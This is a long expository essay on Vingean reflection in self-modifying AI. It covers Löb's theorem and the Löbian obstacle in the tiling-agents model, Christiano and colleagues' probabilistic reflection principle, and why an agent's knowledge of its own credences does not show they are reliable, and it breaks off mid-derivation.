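# Why an agent that knows its own credences still lacks grounds to act on a successor's conclusions

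## What does an agent need before it can act on another reasoner's conclusion?

Theories of self-modifying AI concern agents that can rewrite their own code or build other agents to carry on their work. Such an agent has to decide how far to rely on another reasoner, usually before that reasoner has concluded anything. Alignment researchers call this Vingean reflection, after the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. It draws on mathematical logic and probability theory, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) did much of the early work.

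In the basic case, a parent agent is deciding whether to build a successor. Suppose the successor will run a chemical plant, where turning the wrong valve at the wrong moment causes an explosion. Its one rule is to perform an action only after judging that action safe. The parent can read all of the successor's code and confirms that the rule is there and that nothing overrides it. Should the parent switch the successor on?

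To conclude that the plant will not explode, the parent needs a premise about how reliable the successor's safety judgments are. It has confirmed only that the successor will do what the successor judges safe, and it cannot establish the reliability of those judgments by rereading the successor's rule.

### Credence, proof and soundness

A reasoner can base a verdict on a credence, a degree of belief in a sentence, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. For example, the successor might act whenever its credence in "this action is safe" reaches 0.99. A reasoner can also base a verdict on a proof. Most of the early theory deals with proofs because logicians understand them much better than credences.

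A proof here means a derivation in a formal system, which consists of axioms and rules of inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* defines formal systems so that a mechanical procedure can always decide whether a formula is an axiom and whether a step applies a rule correctly, and therefore whether a string of formulas is a proof. A system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation, and sound if everything it proves is true.

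Soundness is the stronger property, and a parent that settles for consistency can go badly wrong. Suppose we add the axiom "Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent" to Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Peano Arithmetic therefore cannot refute the new axiom, and the enlarged system is consistent as long as Peano Arithmetic is. It is also unsound, because the new axiom is false. A successor that reasoned in this system would never contradict itself, and its proofs would pass every mechanical check. But it would be sure that a computer searching for a contradiction in Peano Arithmetic must eventually find one and stop, and if it planned to close a valve when the search stopped, the valve would stay open forever.

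### Why the parent cannot check the verdicts one by one

If the successor is a much better reasoner than the parent, the parent can't avoid the question of soundness by going through the successor's future verdicts itself. Fallenstein and Soares (2015) argued in *Vingean Reflection* that a self-improving agent has to reason about its smarter successors in abstract terms, because an agent that could predict their actions in detail would already be as smart as they are. They called this the Vingean principle. Any theory of trust must therefore allow a parent to trust a successor without predicting its particular actions or conclusions.

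Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is the usual example. According to Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play chess as well as Deep Blue. Its programmers could not do that, but they ran it anyway. According to LessWrong's *Vingean reflection*, they had reasoned about how the program searched through possible continuations, which gave them a justified but abstract belief that it was trying to win and doing so effectively. They could be fairly sure of the result even though they had little idea what the next move would be.

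In a formal model, the principle means that the successor's observations, internal states and outputs should appear in the parent's argument only inside quantifiers, as Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* puts it. For example, the parent may reason about "every action b that the successor performs", but may not rely on a prediction that the successor will open valve 17 at noon.

Fallenstein and Soares argued that expected utility maximisation, the usual model of a rational agent, does not respect this restriction. A textbook maximiser scores each option by working out its consequences, and the consequences of building a successor depend on everything the successor would then do. They instead used formal proof, as the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available, though they granted that real agents were unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs.

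Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, had given a further reason two years earlier. An agent that modifies itself many times should not run an independent risk of disaster each time. If each of a thousand modifications had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of ruining the agent's goals, the goals would have only about a 37 per cent chance of surviving them all. Testing on sample problems leaves a risk of that kind at every step, whereas a thousand proofs are no riskier than one if their axioms are true. The argument is a good one, but it depends entirely on the truth of the axioms, which the parent will turn out to be unable to certify.

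### The Yudkowsky–Herreshoff model

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) presents the model that made the difficulty precise. "Tiling" refers to a repeating pattern in which an agent approves the construction of a similar agent with the same goals, which then approves another. Yudkowsky released the paper as an unreviewed early draft and warned that it might contain mathematical errors, but the difficulty described here rests on an undisputed theorem.

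Let G be the goal, a sentence about the world. It keeps things simple to choose a goal that an idle successor also meets, such as "the successor causes no explosion", so that doing nothing is always permissible. Let T be a formal system strong enough for arithmetic and for describing the plant and the agents in it. For an action b, write Do(b) for the sentence "the successor performs b". The successor's criterion of action is then:

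*Perform b only if T proves Do(b) → G.*

The successor can generate candidate actions by any method, including search, analogy and guesswork. A separate component, the verifier, allows an action only when it comes with a valid proof. The parent therefore needs to understand only the verifier, which is a simple program, even though the part of the successor that generates ideas may be far too clever for the parent to follow.

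The parent works under the same sort of criterion. Building the successor is one of its possible actions, and it may take that action only if T proves that the goal will hold afterwards.

1. The parent inspects the design and establishes, in T, that the successor obeys its criterion: for every b, if Do(b), then T proves Do(b) → G.
2. It supposes that the successor performs some action b, without knowing which.
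3. From steps 1 and 2 it concludes that T proves Do(b) → G.
4. It concludes that Do(b) → G is true.
5. Since the successor performs b, G holds.

Every step here is sound practice except the fourth. At step 3 the parent knows that a proof exists. At step 4 it asserts what the proof is a proof of. Writing □φ for "T proves φ", the parent has used the premise

□(Do(b) → G) → (Do(b) → G),

and nothing in the inspection gave it that premise. Inspection yields facts about which formulas the successor will derive before it moves. Whether those formulas are true of the plant is another matter, as the successor with the false axiom showed: its verifier would pass inspection too.

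The missing premise is one instance of the trust schema, which covers all statements of the form "if the successor concludes φ, then φ". For a successor that reports credences, the counterpart is P(φ | Q(φ) ≥ p) ≥ p, where P is the parent's credence and Q is the successor's. This means that when the parent learns that the successor's credence in φ is at least p, its own credence in φ should be at least p.

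The assumption that step 1 always succeeds favors the parent, because *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proved that no procedure guaranteed to finish can accept every self-modification that is an improvement and reject all the others. Even perfect inspection would leave step 4 unresolved.

The parent might try to prove the trust schema. In the most interesting case, the successor reasons in T, the same system as the parent. The parent already relies on T, and T contains enough arithmetic to express claims about its own proofs, so it may seem that the parent should be able to prove that whatever T proves is true.

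### Löb's theorem

The answer goes back to a question from pure logic. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked about sentences equivalent to their own provability. Gödel had studied a sentence equivalent to its own *un*provability and shown that it is unprovable, and therefore true. What about the opposite sort? Three years later Martin Löb answered with a more general theorem, whose history and proof the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* sets out:

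*If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.*

So T can establish "if φ is provable here, then φ" only in the trivial case, where it proves φ anyway. (Henkin's sentence is provable, since equivalence with its own provability includes the conditional that the theorem requires.)

Most people find Löb's theorem hard to believe at first. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) illustrates it with the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved conjecture about prime numbers. A mathematician who has no idea whether the hypothesis is true will still want to say that if Peano Arithmetic proves it, then it is true. But if Peano Arithmetic could prove that conditional, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove the Riemann Hypothesis, without using any number theory and even if the hypothesis were false.

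The proof uses three facts about provability, now known as the Löb conditions. They hold for Peano Arithmetic and for any reasonable system that extends it.

- (A) If T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
- (B) T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- (C) T proves □φ → □□φ.

It also uses Gödel's diagonal lemma. For any property that arithmetic can express, the lemma gives a sentence that is equivalent in T to the claim that the sentence itself has that property. Now assume that T proves □φ → φ.

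1. By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence ψ for which T proves ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ). Informally, ψ amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then φ".
2. Apply (A) and (B) to the left-to-right half of step 1. T proves □ψ → □(□ψ → φ).
3. Apply (B) to the right-hand side of step 2. T proves □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ).
4. By (C), T proves □ψ → □□ψ. Together with step 3 this gives □ψ → □φ.
5. By assumption T proves □φ → φ. Together with step 4 this gives □ψ → φ.
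6. But □ψ → φ is the right-hand side of the equivalence in step 1, so T proves ψ.
7. By (A), T proves □ψ.
8. From steps 5 and 7, T proves φ.

The argument uses the assumption only at step 5, to pass from "φ is provable" to φ itself. Without it, the argument reaches only "if ψ is provable, then φ is provable", which is harmless. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case in which φ is a contradiction. "If a contradiction is provable, then it is true" is another way of saying that T is consistent, and by Löb's theorem T can prove this only if T proves a contradiction.

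Alfred Tarski's undefinability theorem of 1933 states, in the informal wording of the Swiss university EPFL, that "arithmetical truth cannot be defined in arithmetic". The parent therefore cannot even write "everything T proves is true" as a single sentence of T's own language. It has to assert its trust one sentence φ at a time, so the trust schema is a family of statements.

### The Löbian obstacle

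In the chemical plant example, suppose the parent proves the missing premise, □(Do(b) → G) → (Do(b) → G), for every action b. By Löb's theorem, with Do(b) → G as φ, T already proves Do(b) → G for every b, including the one that opens the wrong valve. The successor's criterion then rules out no action, because every action has a valid proof that it serves the goal. If the parent can prove the trust schema for all sentences, not just these, T proves every sentence, including "0 = 1".

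Giving the successor more axioms doesn't remove the problem. A system that extends T proves everything T proves, so a parent that could vouch for all the extended system's proofs could also vouch for T's, and Löb's theorem would still apply.

The remaining option is a successor with weaker axioms. Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the usual foundation for mathematics, proves that every theorem of Peano Arithmetic is true, so a parent that reasons in set theory can complete step 4 for a successor that reasons in Peano Arithmetic. When that successor builds its own successor, it will need to use still weaker axioms. A proof-based agent therefore seems able to trust only successors whose axioms are weaker than its own, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff showed in the same paper that technical devices can get around the obstacle, with drawbacks that depend on the device.

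The parent's position is odd because it acts on any proof it finds in T that an action is safe, yet it cannot use a proof in T to approve building a machine that does the same. Step 4 also fails when the parent considers leaving itself running unmodified until tomorrow, because tomorrow's version is a successor that reasons in T.

A parent can act on a successor's conclusion if it has the actual proof, but knowing only that a proof exists is generally not enough. For any particular number n, T can prove "if n encodes a proof of φ, then φ", because it can check n mechanically. If n does encode a proof of φ, then φ is a theorem and the conditional follows. If n doesn't, T can prove that it doesn't, and the conditional holds because its first half is false. The Vingean principle, however, requires the general statement "if *some* number encodes a proof of φ, then φ", since the parent must decide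 before the successor has found its proofs and can refer to them only with a quantifier. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this general statement only when it can already prove φ, so trusting the successor gives the parent no conclusions it couldn't have reached by itself.

Real agents stop searching at some point, and limiting the length of proofs does help in principle. If the successor considers only proofs of up to a million symbols, there are finitely many of them, and T can check them all to settle whether any proves φ. So T can prove the trust schema for that fixed limit. But the check is far too long to be practical, and it amounts to doing all the successor's work in advance. A parent wants a short, general argument that covers every limit k at once, and Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem that is an obstacle to such an argument. Roughly, let p(k) be a statement about k, and let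 the permitted proof length grow fast enough with k. If the system proves for all k that a proof of p(k) within the permitted length would make p(k) true, then it proves p(k) itself for all sufficiently large k.

Gödel's and Löb's theorems concern what a system can derive about itself. They do not show that it is unreasonable to believe Peano Arithmetic is sound, and hardly any mathematician doubts that it is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's account of Gödel's second theorem, many theories can be conclusively argued to be consistent, as long as the argument need not take place inside the theory. A parent might likewise have excellent grounds for trusting a successor that reasons in T, such as stronger axioms or a long record of T's successes, but those grounds must come from outside T.

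Readers of the draft also questioned whether the model had much to do with AI. One commenter on Yudkowsky's announcement suggested that there could be something like ten billion equally plausible models of a self-improving system, so work on any one of them would almost surely prove irrelevant. Yudkowsky replied that the field needed some formal starting point, if only so that people could state exactly what that formalism failed to do. He compared it to chess, where describing a perfect player with unlimited computing power is very far from building Deep Blue, but someone who cannot even describe one is confused about the game. His reply gives a persuasive reason to study the model, but it does little to show that actual systems will meet the obstacle. In *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research* (2015), LaVictoire made the more modest claim that Löb's theorem illustrates the basic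 self-reference involved when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the world, which would be true even if no real agent ever acts on proofs.

### Knowing a belief, trusting it, and acting on someone else's

The model pulls apart three things that ordinary talk of an agent's "trusting its reasoning" runs together.

An agent may know what it believes. A system like T provides this almost automatically, since by condition (A), whenever T proves φ, it also proves that it proves φ. Condition (C) states the same fact within T. But if T is consistent, it cannot prove that any particular sentence is unprovable in T. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, so proving that even one is unprovable would prove T's consistency, which Gödel ruled out. Probabilistic agents can do better. Under the probabilistic reflection principle of Christiano et al., an agent can be certain of its own credences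 to within an arbitrarily small margin.

Believing that one's beliefs are reliable is different from knowing what they are. In T, this belief takes the form □φ → φ, where □ means "I have proved", and by Löb's theorem T can prove it only when it already proves φ. Philosophers and computer scientists often assume the principle without question. Standard logics of knowledge include the truth axiom "if one knows A, then A is true", but the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that no such principle holds for provability. The problem also affects logics of belief, which don't require beliefs to be true. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once their language includes reflective sentences like ψ in the proof above. One of these, KD45, assumes only that an agent never believes a contradiction, not that its beliefs are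 true. Combined with counterparts of the Löb conditions, even this weaker assumption leads to inconsistency, for the same reason that T cannot prove its own consistency. Perfect knowledge of one's own beliefs therefore brings an agent no closer to trusting them, since in these logics the principles that describe self-knowledge are what make self-trust inconsistent.

Having grounds to act on someone else's beliefs does not depend in any simple way on knowing one's own credences or on having good reason to trust them. Imagine a hiker who is certain that her credence in rain is 0.7. She may distrust that credence because she has learned that it rains on only half the days when she feels that confident, and still have every reason to act on the forecast of a weather service with a good record. A surgeon may have justified confidence in his own diagnoses, but this tells him nothing about a colleague's.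 The hiker has information about the weather service, and the surgeon would need information about his colleague. An agent needs such information about the reasoner it relies on, and facts about its own mind cannot replace it.

This last gap is somewhat harder to see in proof-based models, because they usually give parent and successor the same axioms. Trusting the successor then looks much like trusting oneself, and a single theorem rules out both. The gap is clearer with credences, because two agents can each assign coherent probabilities, know those probabilities to many decimal places, and still disagree about whether the valve is safe to open. Credences are also harder to hand over than proofs, because new evidence can lower a credence from 0.99 to 0.2, whereas a valid proof stays valid however many axioms someone adds later. A parent that relies on a better-informed successor's credence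 therefore has to allow that the two of them will differ for good reasons.

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the obstacle from Löb's theorem does not apply to agents who reason probabilistically. But as Demski, Hsia and Rapoport remarked in *Understanding Trust* (2025), he gave no positive result about what such agents could trust.

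## What can a probabilistic reasoner know about its own credences?

Armstrong was building on a month-old result. In March 2013, MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* introduced *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, by Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, and described their result as a "loophole" in Tarski's undefinability theorem. The four accepted that a language cannot define its own truth, but showed that a reasoner can describe its own credences almost perfectly.

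### The probabilistic reflection principle

The agent in the paper starts from a theory T, such as Peano Arithmetic, and gives every sentence φ a credence P(φ). Its language also contains a symbol for its own credences, so it can have beliefs about them. P(φ) is the number the agent assigns, and P('φ'), with quotation marks, is the expression for that number in the agent's language.

The agent's credences are coherent, which means they behave like probabilities over possible worlds. More exactly, as the *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* explains, there is a way to distribute a total weight of 1 over the models of the language (complete, consistent ways for things to be) so that P(φ) is the total weight of the models in which φ is true. Contradictions therefore get credence 0, logically equivalent sentences get equal credences, and P(φ) always equals P(φ and ψ)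 + P(φ and not ψ). The agent also gives credence 1 to everything T proves, however long the proof.

Coherence alone doesn't give the agent any self-knowledge. A coherent agent can be certain of φ and also certain that it is not certain of φ, because the symbol P('φ') could refer to anything. Christiano and his colleagues therefore added a condition that ties the symbol to the actual credences. For every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b:

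*If a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.*

Suppose the agent's credence in rain is 0.7. The condition makes the agent certain that this credence lies between 0.69 and 0.71, and also between 0.6999 and 0.7001, but not that it is exactly 0.7. The remaining margin, which we will call slack, can be as small as we like but never zero.

The principle also has a second direction, from what the agent believes about its credence to what the credence is:

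*If P(a ≤ P('φ') ≤ b) > 0, then a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b.*

This follows from the first direction. Suppose P(φ) were below a. The agent would then be certain that P('φ') is below a, so it would give zero credence to P('φ') lying between a and b. The same reasoning applies if P(φ) is above b. So if the agent gives even a one-in-a-billion chance to its credence in rain lying between 0.6 and 0.8 inclusive, the credence does lie there. People can be wrong about how confident they are, but this agent can be wrong only about exact values.

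### "You assign this sentence a probability below 30%"

Self-referential sentences are the obvious problem for such an agent. Yudkowsky's *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), which announced the result on LessWrong, used the sentence W, "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." By the diagonal lemma, the agent's language contains such a sentence, and the agent is certain that W is equivalent to P('W') < 0.3.

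Suppose the agent's credence in W is above 0.3. By the reflection principle, it is certain that P('W') > 0.3, so it is certain that W is false and its credence in W must be 0, a contradiction. Suppose instead that its credence is below 0.3. Then it is certain that P('W') < 0.3, so it is certain that W is true and its credence must be 1, again a contradiction. Its credence in W must therefore be exactly 0.3.

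The agent avoids the third contradiction that ordinary reasoning would produce here, because it doesn't know that its credence in W is exactly 0.3. If it knew this, it would conclude that W is false, since 0.3 isn't below 0.3, and lower its credence to 0. The principle makes it certain only that P('W') lies in open intervals that contain 0.3, such as the interval from 0.2999 to 0.3001. The intervals "below 0.3" and "above 0.3" both leave out 0.3, so the principle doesn't settle whether P('W') is below, at or above 0.3. The agent gives a 30 per cent chance to its credence being a tiny bit under 0.3 and a 70 per cent chance to its being 0.3 or a tiny bit over. Since W amounts to the claim that it is under, the agent's credence in W is 0.3, as required.

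The example also shows why the intervals must be open. A closed interval includes its endpoints, so we could set a and b both to 0.3. The principle would then make an agent with credence 0.3 in W certain that its credence is exactly 0.3, and the third contradiction would follow. When a commenter on Yudkowsky's announcement asked whether closed intervals might give a neater principle, the reply was that the researchers had tried them "a fair bit" without success.

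The principle also cannot hold in both directions with the same open intervals. Take a sentence G equivalent to P('G') < 1. If the agent's credence in G were below 1, it would be certain of that, and hence certain of G, so its credence would be 1. This contradiction shows that P(G) = 1, which means the agent is certain that P('G') < 1. A two-way principle would let us infer from this certainty that P(G) really is below 1, which is false. Under the one-way principle, the agent just has a false belief about itself. It is certain that its credence in G is below 1, and also certain that it is above 0.99, above 0.999, and so on for every such bound.

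No ordinary number is below 1 but above 1 − 1/n for every whole number n. The agent's beliefs are consistent only because they are true in non-standard models, which contain infinitesimals, positive quantities smaller than 1/n for every ordinary whole number n. This did not much trouble Christiano. He wrote in the discussion that he would have preferred exact statements, but that he never relied on exact comparisons of decimal numbers when writing code. The lost precision is negligible for an agent estimating the chance of rain, but it matters more when the agent reasons about its own reasoning, as it does in Löb's theorem.

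### Why such an agent exists, and why no computer can be one

It isn't obvious that any set of credences satisfies the principle for all sentences at once. W forces one value, and there are infinitely many other sentences about credences, including some about the credence in W. Assigning only credences of 0 and 1 doesn't solve the problem. If an agent gives credence 0 to the sentence "my credence in this is below 0.5", the sentence is true and the principle requires a credence of 1, but a credence of 1 makes the sentence false and the principle then requires 0.

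Christiano and his colleagues used a fixed-point argument to prove that suitable credences exist. They started with agents that each describe some agent correctly, and showed that at least one of them must describe itself.

1. Collect all the coherent ways of assigning credences that give T credence 1. Each of them is a point in an infinite-dimensional cube with one axis, running from 0 to 1, for each sentence. Call the collection A. It is not empty, because we can take any model of T and give credence 1 to whatever is true in it. It is convex, meaning that an average of two of its members is also a member. And it is compact, which means roughly that it has no gaps or missing edges that a sequence of points could run off into.
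2. For each member P of A, write down all the true statements of the form a < P('φ') < b. Together they describe P to within any margin.
3. Let f(P) be the set of all members of A that are certain of every statement in that description. These are the agents that would describe P correctly. There is always at least one, because T contains no axioms about the new symbol, and we can therefore interpret the symbol as P without making anything in T false. The set f(P) is convex too.
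4. Check that f has no sudden breaks. Suppose a sequence of agents P₁, P₂, P₃, … approaches P, a second sequence P′₁, P′₂, P′₃, … approaches P′, and each P′ₙ describes Pₙ correctly. Then P′ must describe P correctly. If P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, then Pₙ(φ) also does from some point on, so from there on P′ₙ is certain that the credence lies between a and b, and so is the limit P′.
5. Apply Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, in its version for infinitely many dimensions. Under the conditions in steps 1 to 4, some P belongs to its own set f(P). That agent describes its own credences correctly, as the reflection principle requires.

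Step 4 would fail for closed intervals. The credences 0.29, 0.299, 0.2999 and so on approach 0.3, which is in the closed interval from 0.3 to 0.5, but none of them is in that interval. The agents describing these credences would never have been certain that the credence was in the interval, so their limit need not be certain of it.

The theorem shows that at least one such agent exists, but it gives no method for finding one and doesn't show that there is only one. For example, the principle allows a credence of either 0 or 1 in the sentence "my credence in this is above 0.5", because the sentence is false if the credence is 0 and true if it is 1.

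No computer program could produce these credences, because the agent is required to know every theorem of T. This would be a problem even for an agent with no beliefs about itself. Suppose a program gave every sentence a number, above 1/2 if Peano Arithmetic proves the sentence and below 1/2 if it refutes it. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence D equivalent to "the program gives D a number no higher than 1/2". Peano Arithmetic can verify the result of any computation that finishes. If the program gives D a number above 1/2, Peano Arithmetic therefore refutes D, and the number should have been below 1/2. If the program gives D 1/2 or less, Peano Arithmetic proves D, and the number should have been above 1/2. So no such program exists. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presented a computable algorithm that assigns probabilities to logical sentences, including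 sentences about its own probabilities, and refines them over time.

### The agent does not believe the principle it satisfies

An agent that satisfies the principle is certain of each particular report about its credences, such as "my credence in rain is between 0.69 and 0.71", but it can't be certain of the general statement that it satisfies the principle. According to the *Walkthrough*'s account of the paper, that certainty would lead to a contradiction. In the discussion under *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Christiano went further, saying that the general statement is true and the agent gives it credence 0.

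The sentence G from earlier, "my credence in G is below 1", shows why. The general principle implies the conditional "if my credence in G is below 1, then I am certain that it is below 1". The first half is G itself, and the agent is certain of it. The second half means that the agent is certain of G, or "my credence in G is 1", which the agent is certain is false. It therefore gives credence 0 to the whole conditional and to any general principle that implies it. The conditional is nevertheless true, because the agent's credence in G is in fact 1, which makes the first half false.

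Christiano and his colleagues noted that one could weaken the principle further, but they did not know whether any version the agent could believe about itself would be strong enough to be interesting. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022), a later study of probability in languages that can discuss their own probabilities, describes a similar limit. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a system that endorses itself through a general principle of "self-recommendation" is inconsistent. Such a principle might seem possible because having probability 1 doesn't entail being true.

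This seriously limits a parent, which has to reason about its successor's credences in general terms. The reflection principle gives the agent infinitely many particular facts about its present credences, but a parent can't use them to argue about credences that nobody has formed yet.

Gary Drescher found a further problem when the agent has to make a decision. Let H be the sentence "my credence in H is below 0.1", so that the agent's credence in H is 0.1. Option A pays 10 if H is false and nothing if H is true. Option B always pays 5. Option A has a 90 per cent chance of paying 10, so it is worth 9 on average and the agent should take it. But Drescher described credences, apparently consistent with the reflection principle, with which the agent takes B. The agent is certain that it will choose B, and it believes that if it were to choose A, H would more likely than not be true. The principle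 doesn't correct this belief, because the agent's credence that it will choose A is no larger than the slack, and the principle doesn't constrain what the agent believes on the supposition of something so improbable. An agent can therefore know its credences to within any margin and still choose badly. Benja Fallenstein, who had run into similar cases, replied that the principle was probably too weak for this kind of decision theory.

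### How slack blocks Löb's theorem

In April 2013, Armstrong asked whether Löb's theorem has a probabilistic version. The obvious version replaces "φ is provable" with "my credence in φ is high", where high means above some threshold, say at least 0.9. The question is then whether an agent that is certain of "if my credence in φ is at least 0.9, then φ is true" must also be certain of φ. If so, a probabilistic agent could trust its own high credences only where it was already certain, and would be no better off than the proof-based agent.

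The original proof used three conditions on provability, and Armstrong wrote down probabilistic versions that seemed reasonable for Christiano's system:

- (A′) If the agent is certain of φ, it is certain that its credence in φ is as close to 1 as we like.
- (B′) The agent is certain that if its credence in φ → ψ is at least 1 − a, and its credence in φ is at least 1 − b, then its credence in ψ is at least 1 − a − b.
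- (C′) The agent is certain that if its credence in φ is at least 1 − a, then it is almost certain that its credence in φ is at least 1 − a − s.

The slack s in (C′) can be as small as we like but must be greater than zero. By the reflection principle, if the agent's actual credence in φ is below 1 − a, the agent knows this, so it is certain that the "if" part of (C′) is false. If its credence is above 1 − a − s, it knows that too, so it is certain that the "then" part is true. Every credence falls under at least one of these cases when s is positive, but if s were zero, a credence of exactly 1 − a would fall under neither.

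We can try to repeat Löb's proof, assuming that the agent is certain of the conditional "if my credence in φ is at least 0.9, then φ".

1. By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence ψ equivalent to "if my credence in ψ is at least 0.95, then φ".
2. Suppose the agent's credence in ψ is at least 0.96. By (A′) and (B′), its credence in the right-hand side of step 1 is nearly as high, and certainly at least 0.93.
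3. By (C′), with a slack of 0.01, it is at least 97 per cent sure that its credence in ψ is at least 0.95.
4. By (B′), steps 2 and 3 give it a credence in φ of at least 0.9.
5. By the assumption, φ is true.

The agent can follow this argument, so it is certain that if its credence in ψ is at least 0.96, then φ. In Löb's original proof, the corresponding result was ψ itself, and two more steps completed the proof. Here ψ is a stronger claim than the result, because under ψ, φ holds once the credence reaches 0.95. The result doesn't cover credences between 0.95 and 0.96. Reducing the slack to 0.001 narrows this gap to the range from 0.95 to 0.951, but no positive slack closes it, so the proof can't be completed this way.

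Armstrong gave a counterexample to the theorem, since a flaw in one proof leaves open whether another might work. Let F be a contradiction, such as "0 = 1". The agent is certain that F is false, so by (A′) it is certain that its credence in "not F" is above 0.99. If it also knows that its credences in F and "not F" add up to 1, it is certain that its credence in F is below 0.01, and therefore below 0.9. A conditional with a false first half is true, so the agent is certain of "if my credence in F is at least 0.9, then F". This is the premise of the probabilistic theorem, yet the agent is certain that F is false.

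The same example applies to any threshold above zero. It also shows that the slack is necessary, because without it the proof in steps 1 to 5 would work with F in place of φ, and the agent would become certain of a contradiction. Armstrong concluded that no coherent system can have (C′) without slack while knowing that the credences in a sentence and its negation add up to 1.

The probabilistic agent can be certain that it does not believe F, and this extra self-knowledge keeps the theorem from applying to it. A proof-based agent lacks this self-knowledge because a consistent theory T cannot prove that any sentence is unprovable in T, not even "0 = 1".

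### What the counterexample leaves out

The agent accepts the trust schema for F only because it knows that its credence in F is low. The schema applies only to high credences, so it holds vacuously here, whether or not F is true. The agent has learned nothing about whether its high credences tend to be right, so accepting the schema gives it no reason to rely on them.

The schema is no more informative for sentences the agent does believe. Suppose its credence in φ is 0.95. It is certain that this credence is at least 0.9, so it gives the conditional "if my credence in φ is at least 0.9, then φ" the same credence it already gives φ, 0.95. When the agent reasons about its own present credences, it knows (except exactly at the threshold) whether the first half of the conditional is true, and the conditional can never give it a reason to change its mind.

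A parent doesn't know its successor's credences in advance, so it could learn something new from the schema, but only if those credences have some connection with the facts. Armstrong's argument shows that one theorem doesn't prevent a probabilistic agent from accepting such a connection, but it gives no reason to think the connection exists.

### Hopes and doubts in 2013

Armstrong saw no real problem with identical probabilistic systems trusting each other to within an arbitrarily small bound. When a reader asked whether defining an ideal self-modifying AI would still be hard once the obstacle was removed, the answer was that the work was "pretty much done", because an agent could trust its future copies probabilistically without weakening its mathematics, though this would require credences that were both defined and computable, which was "not a trivial task". The mathematics does not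 fully support this optimism. Removing the obstacle is necessary for an agent to trust its copies, but Armstrong had not derived that trust from any property of the copies, and a copy that has spent a day gathering evidence will no longer have the same credences.

In his announcement, Yudkowsky called the result a possible "fundamental triumph" over Tarski's theorem and some of Gödel's limits. He recalled that the group had spent a week proving that one version after another couldn't work before it found one that might. But he warned that the Löbian obstacle was not resolved. He wrote that no one could claim to have resolved it without a computable version of the theory and a worked example of a self-modifying agent using it, neither of which the 2013 theorem provided.

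Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student, made the sharpest criticism later that year, in a LessWrong discussion about whether theoretical research is inefficient. He agreed that the result was interesting but thought MIRI had by then "oversold" it, and he doubted that the Löbian obstacle mattered much for AI. People predict their own future behaviour well enough without solving it, he argued, and computer scientists routinely prove facts about programs even though no method works for every program. He thought a self-modifying system could do the same by choosing successors that are easy to analyse.

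Steinhardt's second point is a good answer to the worry that the parent cannot establish what its successor does. It is a weaker answer to the chemical plant problem, which remains even when the parent's inspection succeeds. A successor simple enough for the parent to analyse completely would avoid this problem, but it would not be the much better reasoner that the Vingean principle is about.

Christiano agreed that MIRI's director, Luke Muehlhauser, had overstated the result's significance, and described his own work as "plausibly but not obviously a significant contribution". But he defended the problem, arguing that even if people manage well in practice, nobody had a formal framework for reasoning of the form "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality". His theorem doesn't provide one, because it relates an agent's beliefs about its credences only to those credences.

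## Why does knowing a credence not show that it is reliable?

Christiano's theorem barely restricts what the agent believes about the rest of the world. The agent's starting theory T must be consistent, but it need not be true. We can therefore apply the theorem to two different theories and get two agents that know their own credences equally well, although only one is fit to run the chemical plant.

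Suppose 18 of the plant's 20 valves are safe to turn and the other two, including valve 17, are dangerous. The accurate agent starts from Peano Arithmetic plus a correct list of the safe and dangerous valves, and the mistaken agent starts from the same theory with every entry in the list reversed. Both theories are consistent, so for each there is a coherent agent that satisfies the probabilistic reflection principle. The accurate agent has credence 0 in "valve 17 is safe" and is certain that this credence is below 0.001. The mistaken agent has credence 1 in the same sentence and is certain that this credence is above 0.999. Both agents are right about their own credences, but the mistaken agent is ready to turn valve 17.

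Both agents would answer accurately if asked about their credences. The principle links an agent's credence in a sentence to its beliefs about that credence, and it would still hold if every valve in the plant became dangerous overnight. Someone deciding which agent to put in charge would have to inspect the valves.

Having good evidence doesn't always make an agent's credence reliable, even if the agent knows exactly what that credence is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* describes two people, Anton and Ana, who draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Anton has reasoned correctly and Ana hasn't. Both then learn that people in their condition get such questions right only 60 per cent of the time. On one proposed rule, each should now be 60 per cent confident in their own conclusion. Ana can follow that rule and know how confident she is, but she still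 has no way of discovering that the mistake was hers.

### Treating one's own credence as evidence

People who trust a thermometer adjust their estimate of the temperature when they read it. An agent might try to use its own credences in the same way. It finds that its credence in φ is 0.95 and asks how likely φ is, given that credence.

Let R be the sentence "my credence in φ lies between 0.94 and 0.96". By the definition of conditional probability,

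P(φ | R) = P(φ and R) / P(R).

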